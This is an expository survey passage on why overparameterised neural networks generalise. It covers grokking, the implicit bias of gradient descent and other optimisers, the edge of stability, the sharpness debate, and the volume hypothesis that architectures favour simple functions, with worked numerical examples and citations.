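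In the same year, Chizat showed that depth can substitute for width in residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input. If the network has L layers of M hidden units each, and the vectors that pass between layers have a fixed size, its difference from the infinite limit after a fixed number of training steps is of the order of 1/L + 1/√(L·M). For 100 layers of 1,000 units, these terms are 0.01 and about 0.003, before multiplying by constants that the theory does not specify.

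Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica showed in 2019 that, in networks without residual connections, the random variation of the tangent kernel grows with the ratio of depth to width. If depth and width grow together, the kernel does not converge to a fixed function, even in the limit of infinite size. A statement about "very large networks" should therefore specify which dimensions grow and at what relative rates. For transformers, these dimensions also include the number and size of attention heads and the length of the text.

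### Grokking

In some experiments, networks generalise long after they have fitted their training data. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. In one experiment, they trained a network on half the division table and tested it on the rest. It fitted the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million to do equally well on the other half. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, made networks generalise much sooner.

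In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a small transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. It represented each number a by the sine and cosine of wa for a few frequencies w, and combined them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

These waves repeat every 113 steps, so they handle the wrapping automatically. Nanda and colleagues found that this mechanism developed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, when training removed the weights used for memorising.

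Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a delayed switch from lazy to rich training. The network first fits the training data as a kernel method would, using its random initial features. If those features are poorly suited to the task, test error stays high. Small changes in the features accumulate until the network finds a solution that generalises. They argue that grokking requires a poor initial kernel, a slow start to feature learning, and enough data to identify the rule but not so much that the kernel solution already generalises. In a two-layer network that learned a polynomial, they could control the delay by changing the output scale, and grokking occurred without weight decay.

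A 2024 proof by Mohamad Amin Mohamadi and colleagues supports this account. It shows that a learner in the kernel regime that treats all numbers alike cannot generalise on modular addition unless it sees a constant fraction of the addition table, however large the table is. The reason is similar to the problem with the 499,500 pairs. Networks that learn features can generalise from a smaller and smaller fraction as the table grows.

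Vikrant Varma and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2023, based on weight decay. A network can fit the data by memorising it or by computing the rule. Memorising needs larger weights for every additional example, while the weights needed to compute the rule stay the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical amount of data, computing the rule takes smaller weights than memorising, and weight decay slowly shifts the network towards it. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a small enough subset of the data, and their experiments confirmed this. Their theory explains why the network ends up computing the rule, but it is incomplete, since grokking also occurs without weight decay.

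Rounding errors complicate the comparison. Lucas Prieto and colleagues reported in 2025 that, without weight decay, networks trained on these tasks often become so confident on the training examples that the computed loss rounds to exactly zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, and learning stops before the network generalises. When they changed the output function to avoid this, the networks grokked without weight decay. Weight decay had therefore seemed necessary partly because it prevented this rounding problem.

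Delayed generalisation can occur without feature learning. Noam Levi and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear models grok if a prediction counts as correct once its error falls below a threshold. If the training error shrinks like e^(−t) and the test error like e^(−0.01t), both starting at 1, they cross a threshold of 0.01 at t ≈ 4.6 and t ≈ 460. Test accuracy jumps a hundred times later than training accuracy, though both errors fall smoothly from the start. Experimenters therefore have to measure the features to attribute grokking to feature learning, for instance by checking whether the tangent kernel changed before the test error fell.

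## Which solution gradient descent selects

A popular explanation of why overparameterised networks generalise is that the training algorithm tends to find a good solution among the many that fit the training data, although nothing in the loss favours it. Theorists call this tendency implicit bias because it comes from the update rule and the starting point, not from an explicit penalty. They can prove which solution gradient descent reaches in linear models, but most of the evidence on deep networks is experimental, and researchers disagree about what it shows.

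### Linear regression

In linear regression with squared error, gradient descent from zero reaches the smallest-norm solution. The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on that example. Every step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. Any other solution w′ differs from the result w by a vector v perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w, since otherwise its predictions on those inputs would differ. By Pythagoras, ‖w′‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖², so w′ has the larger norm.

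Suppose the only training example has the input (1, 2) and the output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it. From (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at (1, 2), which has a squared norm of 5. From (3, 0), it moves in the same direction and stops at (3.4, 0.8), which has a squared norm of 12.2. In each case, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to its starting point.

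The result also depends on the scale of the features. Halving the second feature throughout the data changes the training input to (1, 1), and gradient descent from zero then stops at (2.5, 2.5). That model predicts 2.5 for the new input (1, 0), whereas the original model predicts 1. The smallest-norm rule therefore helps only if the scale of the features suits the task.

### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss of a linear classifier on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). If the data are linearly separable, some w classifies every training example correctly, and doubling that w reduces the loss. No finite w is optimal, so the weights grow without bound during training. Only the direction of w affects the classification.

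Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example, and this separator makes it as large as possible. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than ln ln t for the rest. The theorem requires separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a learning rate below a threshold that depends on the data. The starting point does not matter, which *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts with the regression case.

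This happens because late in training each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y w·x). If the nearest example has y w·x = 10 and another has 20, the nearest counts about 22,000 times as much. This ratio grows with the weights, so eventually each step adds only the nearest examples. The direction of w becomes a positive combination of those examples, which characterises the maximum-margin separator.

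The weights converge very slowly to their limiting direction. Their distance from it falls only like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about 1,000 but only halves the distance. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why training can keep improving a classifier after it has fitted every training example. The test loss may rise at the same time, because larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes.

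When the inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many directions can separate the data, and some of them generalise badly. Under the theorem, gradient descent finds the direction with the largest margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that this helps because standard bounds guarantee a small generalisation gap for classifiers with a large margin. For n examples with inputs of length at most B and a margin γ, the bound on the gap is about B/(γ√n), ignoring constant factors, regardless of the number of weights. With 50,000 examples and a margin one twentieth of B, that is about 0.09. If the labels are random, gradient descent still finds the largest margin available, but that margin is usually too small for a useful bound.

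### Deep linear networks and matrix factorisation

Deep linear networks compute only linear functions, but their training is nonlinear because their weight matrices multiply one another. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports that fully connected networks of this kind have the same maximum-margin bias in the long run when trained on separable data with exponential loss.

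Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended part of this result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Many networks without bias terms have this property. They proved that once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, and the weights can only approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. Those conditions may also hold where the margin is not a local maximum, so the theorem is weaker than the one for linear models. *Position* (2026) cites their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR networks, where the margin kept growing.

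In regression, depth makes gradient descent learn strong patterns before weak ones, which Simon and colleagues call a greedy low-rank bias. Suppose the data contain two independent components, with target strengths of 10 and 1. A one-layer model reduces the error in both at the same relative rate. In a two-layer model with balanced weights, the learned strength m of a component with target s changes at the rate

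dm/dt = 2m(s − m)

If both components start at m = 0.001, then at t = 0.8 the network has learned 99.9% of the strong component and 0.5% of the weak one. Learning strong components first can help generalisation if the weak ones are mostly noise and training stops before the network fits them. Smaller starting weights and greater depth strengthen this tendency to learn strong components first.

For a while, theorists hoped to describe this bias as the minimisation of some norm. In 2017 Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues studied how gradient descent fills in the missing entries of a matrix by training a product of two matrices, starting from near zero. They conjectured that it finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed in 2020 that no norm describes the bias in general. Their example is a two-by-two matrix with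 a missing top-left entry x, a 0 at the bottom right and 1s in the other two places.

The completed matrix has determinant −1 whatever x is. But with very small steps and balanced layers, gradient descent cannot change the determinant's sign, and about half of all random starts have a positive determinant. Suppose that from such a start the network fits the two 1s exactly but still has an error of ε in the bottom-right entry. The determinant is then xε − 1, which is positive only if xε is greater than 1. With ε = 0.01, x must exceed 100. As ε goes to zero, x grows without limit, and so does every norm of the matrix, although x = 0 would have kept them all small. The matrix also gets ever closer to rank 1, so the outcome can be described as low rank but not as minimising any norm.

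The solution that gradient descent selects is harder to describe in nonlinear networks. Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved in 2021 that, for squared loss, no explicit function of the parameters exactly characterises this selection, even in a network with a single rectified linear unit.

### Flat minima and the learning rate

Lacking a norm that gradient descent minimises, many researchers have looked at the shape of the loss around the solution. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better, because their weights can be written with few digits, which gives the network a short description. PAC-Bayes bounds with Gaussian noise favour flat regions for a similar reason. The usual measure of sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction,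 which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

The learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. On the quadratic loss ½cx², with curvature c, one step with learning rate η gives

x ← (1 − ηc) · x

This shrinks x only if the curvature c is below 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01. If c is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x changes sign and shrinks. If c is 250, the factor is −1.5, and after ten steps x is 58 times as large as at the start.

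### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually rises to this limit during training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, so there is no randomness from sampling batches. In one experiment they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed near 200, and the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods.

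The same pattern appeared in many architectures, including a transformer trained on text. When the experimenters lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again, so the learning rate had been holding it down. Training VGG, a standard image network, on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with extremely small steps let the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Convergence proofs that assume the loss falls at every step therefore do not apply to practical learning rates.

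When each step uses a random batch, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, though larger learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues state that they do not claim their measure of sharpness is connected to generalisation.

### Central flows

A loss with two parameters shows why the oscillations do not lead to divergence:

L(x, v) = ½ · v · x² − g · v

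Here g is a small positive constant, and v is the curvature in the x direction. While x is near zero, gradient descent lowers the loss by increasing v, which makes the valley steeper. With η = 0.01, x starts to oscillate with growing amplitude once v passes 200. But the gradient with respect to v is ½x² − g, so v falls again when x² exceeds 2g. While v hovers near 200, x² must average 2g.

Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2022 that real networks have the same feedback, which appears only in the third-order terms of the loss. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the oscillations to get an equation for the smoothed path. If only one direction has reached the limit, it is

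dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ² · ∇S(w)]

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. They choose σ² so that S stays at 2/η. In the example above this gives σ² = 2g. The equation amounts to following the loss gradient after removing the part that would increase the sharpness.

Their experiments compared this path with actual training on several architectures. For a vision transformer, for example, the predicted weights stayed close to the real ones, while gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, drifted away from them. The derivation is heuristic, so most of the support for the equation comes from these experiments, which cover only full-batch training. The equation also does not explain the initial rise in sharpness. Simon and colleagues report that this rise has been proved for deep linear networks but not explained quantitatively for realistic ones,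 and they list how the altered path affects the learned network as an open problem.

### Does flatness explain generalisation?

Several experiments have linked flatness to low test error. Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test accuracy. Yiding Jiang and colleagues later compared about 40 measures across thousands of convolutional networks and found that some sharpness measures were among the best predictors of the generalisation gap. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that the gap was 1.61 percentage points larger with large batches than with small ones, and that the largest curvature was 11.8 times as high. This is weak evidence, because the study was small and batch size also changes other aspects of training.

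The most serious objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network with rectified units, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Take the network a · max(0, w·x), trained with loss ½(output − y)² on the single example x = 1, y = 1. At w = a = 1, the sharpness is a² + w² = 2. At w = 0.01 and a = 100, the function is the same but the sharpness is about 10,000. Dinh and colleagues also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around any minimum with nonzero layers has infinite volume, so that measure of flatness cannot distinguish between these minima.

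One reply is that training rarely reaches such lopsided minima. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps w² − a² constant, so a balanced network stays balanced. Another reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. In the example, the relative sharpness is 2w²a², which equals 2 for both versions of the network. Such measures remove the problem of scale, but they don't predict generalisation reliably. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several of them on image networks trained from scratch and on larger pretrained models after fine-tuning. Sharpness often correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution.

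Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proved in 2023 that the answer depends on the architecture and the data even for two-layer networks. In some of their cases every flattest solution generalises. In others some flattest solutions generalise badly, and algorithms that seek flat minima may find either kind. Flatness can accompany good generalisation, then, but it isn't a general cause of it. (Singular learning theory measures the volume of low-loss regions differently, through the learning coefficient.)

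### Training without random batches

Full-batch gradient descent can match the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent, whose randomness many accounts credit with steering networks towards good minima. In 2021, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with both methods. Ordinary stochastic training reached a test accuracy of about 95.7%, while a naive full-batch version reached only about 75%. Full-batch training matched the stochastic result after they trained for longer, limited the size of the gradient, added a penalty on its norm and did further tuning.

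Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation, at least on this task. The optimiser's bias may still matter, because Geiping and colleagues replaced the implicit bias of small-batch training, which theorists had already derived, with an explicit penalty that imitates it.

### Adam, Muon and other current optimisers

Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In its simplest form, Adam moves every weight at the same speed. Starting from zero on the example with input (1, 2) and output 5, this form of Adam stops at weights (1.67, 1.67). Plain gradient descent stops at weights (1, 2), which have a smaller norm but a larger maximum weight.

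Adam has a corresponding bias in classification. In 2024 Chenyang Zhang and colleagues proved that full-batch Adam on separable data maximises the margin relative to the largest weight, if the learning rate shrinks suitably and a small constant in Adam's formula is negligible. In 2025 Beomhan Baek and colleagues found that, on certain datasets, a version of Adam that processes one example at a time converges to the ordinary maximum-margin separator instead.

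Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts each update so that the update's singular values are about equal. Moonshot AI used it in 2025 to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. That year, Chen Fan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, Muon maximises the margin relative to the largest singular value of the weights. Also in 2025, Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues studied a simplified version that learns strong and weak components at the same rate, which helped it with rare classes. Developers have trained capable models with Muon, which suggests that gradient descent's preference for strong components isn't essential to generalisation.

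The choice of optimiser can matter a great deal in principle. In 2017, Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed a separable problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors while Adam does hardly better than guessing. They also found that adaptive methods such as Adam performed worse on test data in several practical tasks. In 2019, however, Dami Choi and colleagues found that Adam never did worse than simpler methods in their experiments when they tuned all its settings.

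Among the optimisers now in use, the central-flow analysis covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. According to this analysis, RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. Simon and colleagues consider the account of stochastic and adaptive optimisers incomplete. The margin theorems are also far from how language models are trained, because they describe endless training on data that the model fits perfectly. Developers typically train on most of the text only once or a few times and stop while the loss is still well above zero.

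The proofs establish which solution gradient descent selects in linear regression and separable linear classification, and give partial results for homogeneous networks and some newer optimisers. The edge of stability and the accuracy of central flows in realistic networks are experimental findings. No one has proved that the optimiser's choice of solution is why deep networks generalise, and the evidence is mixed. Quite different optimisers produce networks that generalise well, which suggests that much of the useful bias comes from something other than the optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026) also prove in *Deep lifts* that even networks drawn at random from those that fit the data can generalise if a much smaller network could explain the same data.

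## The preference of network architectures for simple functions

Much of a network's useful bias may come from its architecture rather than the optimiser. Perhaps most of the parameter settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, so almost any search would end at one that generalises. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls this idea the volume hypothesis. Its general form is that, apart from the loss, the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces is how much of the parameter space each kind of network occupies.

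### From parameters to functions

An architecture turns each list of parameters θ into a function f_θ. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study this correspondence. Many different parameter settings usually give the same function. If we draw the parameters at random from a distribution p(θ), the probability of getting a function f is

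P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] · p(θ) dθ

where the bracket equals 1 if θ computes f and 0 otherwise.

The preference appears even in a single unit with one binary input x. The unit outputs 1 if c + wx > 0 and 0 otherwise, so it can compute four functions. If c and w are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance, the point (c, w) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The unit always outputs 1 if c > 0 and c + w > 0, which covers 135 of the 360 degrees and so has probability 3/8. Always outputting 0 has the same probability. Copying the input and negating it have probability 1/8 each. The constant functions are more likely because both outputs depend on c and therefore tend to agree.

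Training data S rule out the functions that do not fit. For a function that does fit, the remaining probability is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. This is Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior. It describes a learner that draws random parameters until a network gets every training example right. The data do not change the relative probabilities of the functions that remain, so this learner's preferences among them come entirely from the architecture and p(θ).

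### A limit on the probability of complex functions

In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived a bound for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs, which Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−α·K̃(f) + β)

K̃(f) is a computable approximation to the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants α and β depend on the map but not on f.

The reason is that probable functions have short descriptions. Anyone who knows the architecture and p(θ) can in principle work out every P(f) and give the likeliest functions the shortest codewords. This takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f, plus a description of the map itself:

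K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + K(map) + a constant

Describing a function with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes only about ten bits more than describing the map. The description of the map is short even for a large network, because it only needs to include how to read in the parameters and evaluate the layers.

The bound limits how probable a complex function can be, but it allows simple functions to be improbable too. It would hold even if all functions of seven binary inputs were equally likely, because each would have probability 2^(−128) and none needs much more than 128 bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the argument predicts the form of the bias only if there is one. The argument also does not determine α, β or which computable measure to use for K̃.

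### Random networks with seven inputs

To measure the bias, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 rectified units and one binary output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions. In the actual sample of ten billion, some functions appeared very often. The r-th most common function had a probability close to

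P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 · r)

so the most common one accounted for about 1% of the sample. This formula, a version of Zipf's law, has no adjustable constants.

Valle Pérez and colleagues extrapolated from the formula to estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. A sample of ten billion cannot measure probabilities much below 10^(−10), so it directly covers only about eight orders of magnitude.

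They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct phrases that a compression algorithm needs to rebuild the string. All the common functions had low complexity. Probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function. Drawing the weights from a different distribution had little effect. Simpler labellings were also more likely for a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although there they had to estimate the probabilities indirectly.

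They also used P(S) in a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior over functions. The bound applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so using it for trained networks assumes that training samples them in a similar way. On two-class tasks with 10,000 training examples, the bound on a convolutional network's error was 13.4% on MNIST (actual error 2.3%) and 48.5% on CIFAR-10 (actual error 32.0%). The MNIST bound corresponds to a probability of roughly 10^(−620) that a random network gets all 10,000 labels right, compared with 10^(−3010) for coin flips. The architecture's bias is therefore enormous, but training a network by drawing random ones until one fits would still be impossible in practice.

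### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds functions about as often as random sampling would. In the main experiment, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped training as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels for 100 test images. They counted each of the 2^100 (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of test labels as a different function, and repeated the whole procedure a million times to estimate the probability of each pattern under SGD.

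They could not sample random networks directly, so they used the infinite-width limit, where a random network's outputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, called a Gaussian process. A computer can condition this distribution on the training data. They drew a million functions from it too.

The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the SGD sample and 99.96% of the Gaussian process sample. For the most common functions, the probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for other optimisers, including Adam, and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser makes smaller adjustments.

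The agreement is less surprising than 10³⁰ possible functions might suggest, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. Two methods with similar error rates on each image will then assign similar probabilities to whole patterns of labels, so the experiment mostly compares 100 error rates. It also compares trained networks of finite width with random networks of infinite width. The Gaussian process does not learn features, so its low error suggests that feature learning adds little on this task. The same experiment on a task that requires feature learning would be a stronger test.

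Methods with nearly the same average error can find different functions. The neural tangent kernel had an error of 1.69%, but it missed functions that made up about a third of the SGD sample.

### Changing the bias on purpose

A stronger test is to change the architecture's bias and see whether generalisation changes with it. This is difficult with rectified units, because the scale of the random weights hardly affects P(f). In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; journal version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues instead used tanh units, which respond almost linearly to small inputs and level off at −1 and 1 for large ones. When the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and complex functions become more likely.

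The networks had ten layers of 40 tanh units and took the same seven binary inputs. Each was trained on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with a weight scale of 1 generalised well, and those with a weight scale of 8 did much worse. Networks at both scales did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the training data did no better than chance on any target.

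Even at a scale of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a function of complexity 20 is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as one of complexity 120, but all the functions of complexity 120 together are about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as all those of complexity 20. For the network with the smaller weights, the measured total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity.

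Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict what training would find without simulating it. They estimated the probability of ending at a function of complexity K after m examples as

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε(K))^m

where P(K) is the total prior probability at that complexity and ε(K) is the average error of the most accurate functions they found there. The prediction captured the main trends in the functions that a variant of SGD found, at both weight scales and for several targets.

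On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger weights again made complex functions more likely and increased the test error. These results are harder to interpret because larger weights also change the gradients, and the networks were too big for the same calculation. The experimenters could not make the bias towards simple functions much stronger than it is in standard networks, so they only tested weakening it.

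### Training by guessing

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues trained neural networks without gradients. Their method, guess and check, draws random weights until a network classifies all the training examples correctly. They reported that these networks did about as well on test data as SGD-trained networks with a similar normalised loss, and concluded that the optimiser's bias is secondary.

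The method works only for tiny training sets. A random function matches 16 binary labels with probability 1 in 65,536, and 32 labels with probability 1 in about 4 billion. A network's bias improves these odds, but the compute required still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison was flawed because its result depended on the starting weights. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. For both SGD and guessing, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the images perfectly under each choice of starting weights. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's study, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing stayed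 about the same.

Large starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They make the network's outputs large, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and training stops with a small margin. Guessing is unaffected, because rescaling a layer of rectified units changes the size of the outputs but not the classification.

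An unbiased learner would be right about half the time, so random networks are already about 33 percentage points better than chance on this task, and SGD adds another 13 or 14. When Peleg and Hein made the networks wider, SGD improved but guessing barely changed, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Making the networks deeper worsened both methods in similar ways, so they attribute that effect to the architecture. They confirmed the main results with a fully connected network and a small ResNet, but tested only two-class tasks with few examples.

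The optimiser may matter less when there is more training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied binary networks with a sampling method from physics that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The method does not rely on random guesses that happen to fit the training data, so it can handle larger training sets. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their training sets differed greatly in size.

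Measuring the volumes of minima directly could provide another test, but only if the training set is held fixed. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that more data should shrink every minimum's volume, since new examples penalise parameter changes that previously made no difference. The hypothesis therefore predicts only that gradient descent finds larger minima than the alternatives for the same training set.

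*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation when the network is wide compared with its depth, so good generalisation there requires gradient descent. Razin and Cohen used the same simplified setting to show that no norm describes gradient descent's bias.

### Why random networks can generalise

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang give a theoretical reason why a random network that fits the data can generalise. They assume rectified units, weights limited to a fixed range, and a target that some small network approximates closely. The learner picks a parameter setting uniformly at random from all those that make a large network fit the training data to within a small tolerance.

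Suppose the small network has layers of w units and the large one has D layers of W units. One can embed the small network in the large one by giving the extra units strongly negative biases and only weak connections from the original units. The extra units then always output zero, so their outgoing weights can take any permitted value. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the large network has about 10 million weights, but the construction restricts only about 100,000 of them.

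Suppose each restricted weight may vary over at least a fraction 1/q of its range. The embedded copies then occupy at least about q^(−wWD) of the parameter space. A network with error rate t fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−tn), so networks with an error of t or more that still fit occupy, on average, at most that fraction of the space. Once t · n is well above wWD · ln q, they are a negligible part of the networks that fit. The error of a random fitting network is therefore, with high probability, at most about

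wWD · ln q / n

up to constants. For a general small network of depth d, ln q can grow in proportion to d. In 2024 Gon Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result for weights restricted to a finite set of values. Madhow and Wang's version allows continuous weights and, under further assumptions, some wrong labels.

This bound is vacuous at realistic scale. In the example, wWD/n is 2 for 50,000 examples, even without ln q and the constants. The bound increases with W, though more slowly than the number of weights, so it does not explain why wider networks often do better. If m of the labels are wrong, the bound increases by about mW/n, again ignoring logarithms and constants. With 1,000 units per layer, one wrong label in a thousand makes it vacuous. The paper's main results are theorems, and Madhow and Wang acknowledge that no one could run this learner in practice. Their theorem does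 not contradict the one about matrix factorisation, because the bound gives no useful guarantee when the width grows and the number of examples stays fixed.

### Which functions count as simple

The argument from simplicity also depends on how one measures simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes this as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. For finite data, one can choose a programming language that makes any given function look simple. The complexities measured in two languages differ by at most a constant, but for a function of 128 bits that constant may be larger than the function's description. Lempel–Ziv complexity has a similar weakness because it depends on the order in which one lists the inputs.

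A function can be simple, in the sense of having a short program, and still be very improbable under P(f), which the upper bound allows. The parity function, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, is an example. It has a very short program, but its output changes whenever any single input changes, and standard fully connected networks favour functions that vary slowly.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects more generally that the newer explanations lack the kind of proof that classical learning theory provides. The classical proofs show that a simple class of models generalises well, whereas the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of a single model. The description-length bound gives each network its own penalty, but it is not a counterexample, because it holds equally well for a code that gives short names to intricate functions, as long as the code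 is fixed before anyone sees the data. The bound gives a better guarantee when the prior suits the data, and simplicity helps only if the data are simple by the same measure.

Not all networks prefer simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues compared random networks with different components and found that the preference depends on design choices such as the use of rectified units. With some other activation functions and large weights, random networks favour complex functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* cites later work by Teney and colleagues in which rectified networks were close to optimal for image classification but inadequate for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Engineers adopted rectified units because they worked well on the tasks people cared about, which may partly explain why the units' bias suits those tasks.

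A simple function can also fit the training data by relying on a feature that may not predict the class in other data. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with two coordinates that each predict the class. One threshold on the first coordinate separates the classes, while the second coordinate needs several. Networks relied on the first, even when the second would have given a larger margin. This does no harm on new data from the same source, but the network will fail if the first coordinate stops predicting the class, even if the second still does.

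### No free lunch and real data

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all labellings equally, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that this average has little bearing on practice because real learning problems share a great deal of structure. Compression can reveal such structure, because the probability that a code fixed in advance shortens a random labelling by k or more bits is at most 2^(−k). The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits to write out. If a model can encode these labels, given the images, in 160,000 bits, including the description of the model, the probability that random labels would compress this much is at most 2^(−6000).

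In experiments that support their argument, Goldblum and colleagues found that convolutional networks, designed for images, could also compress the labels of unrelated tabular datasets. They also found that even language models with random weights were more likely to generate simple sequences.

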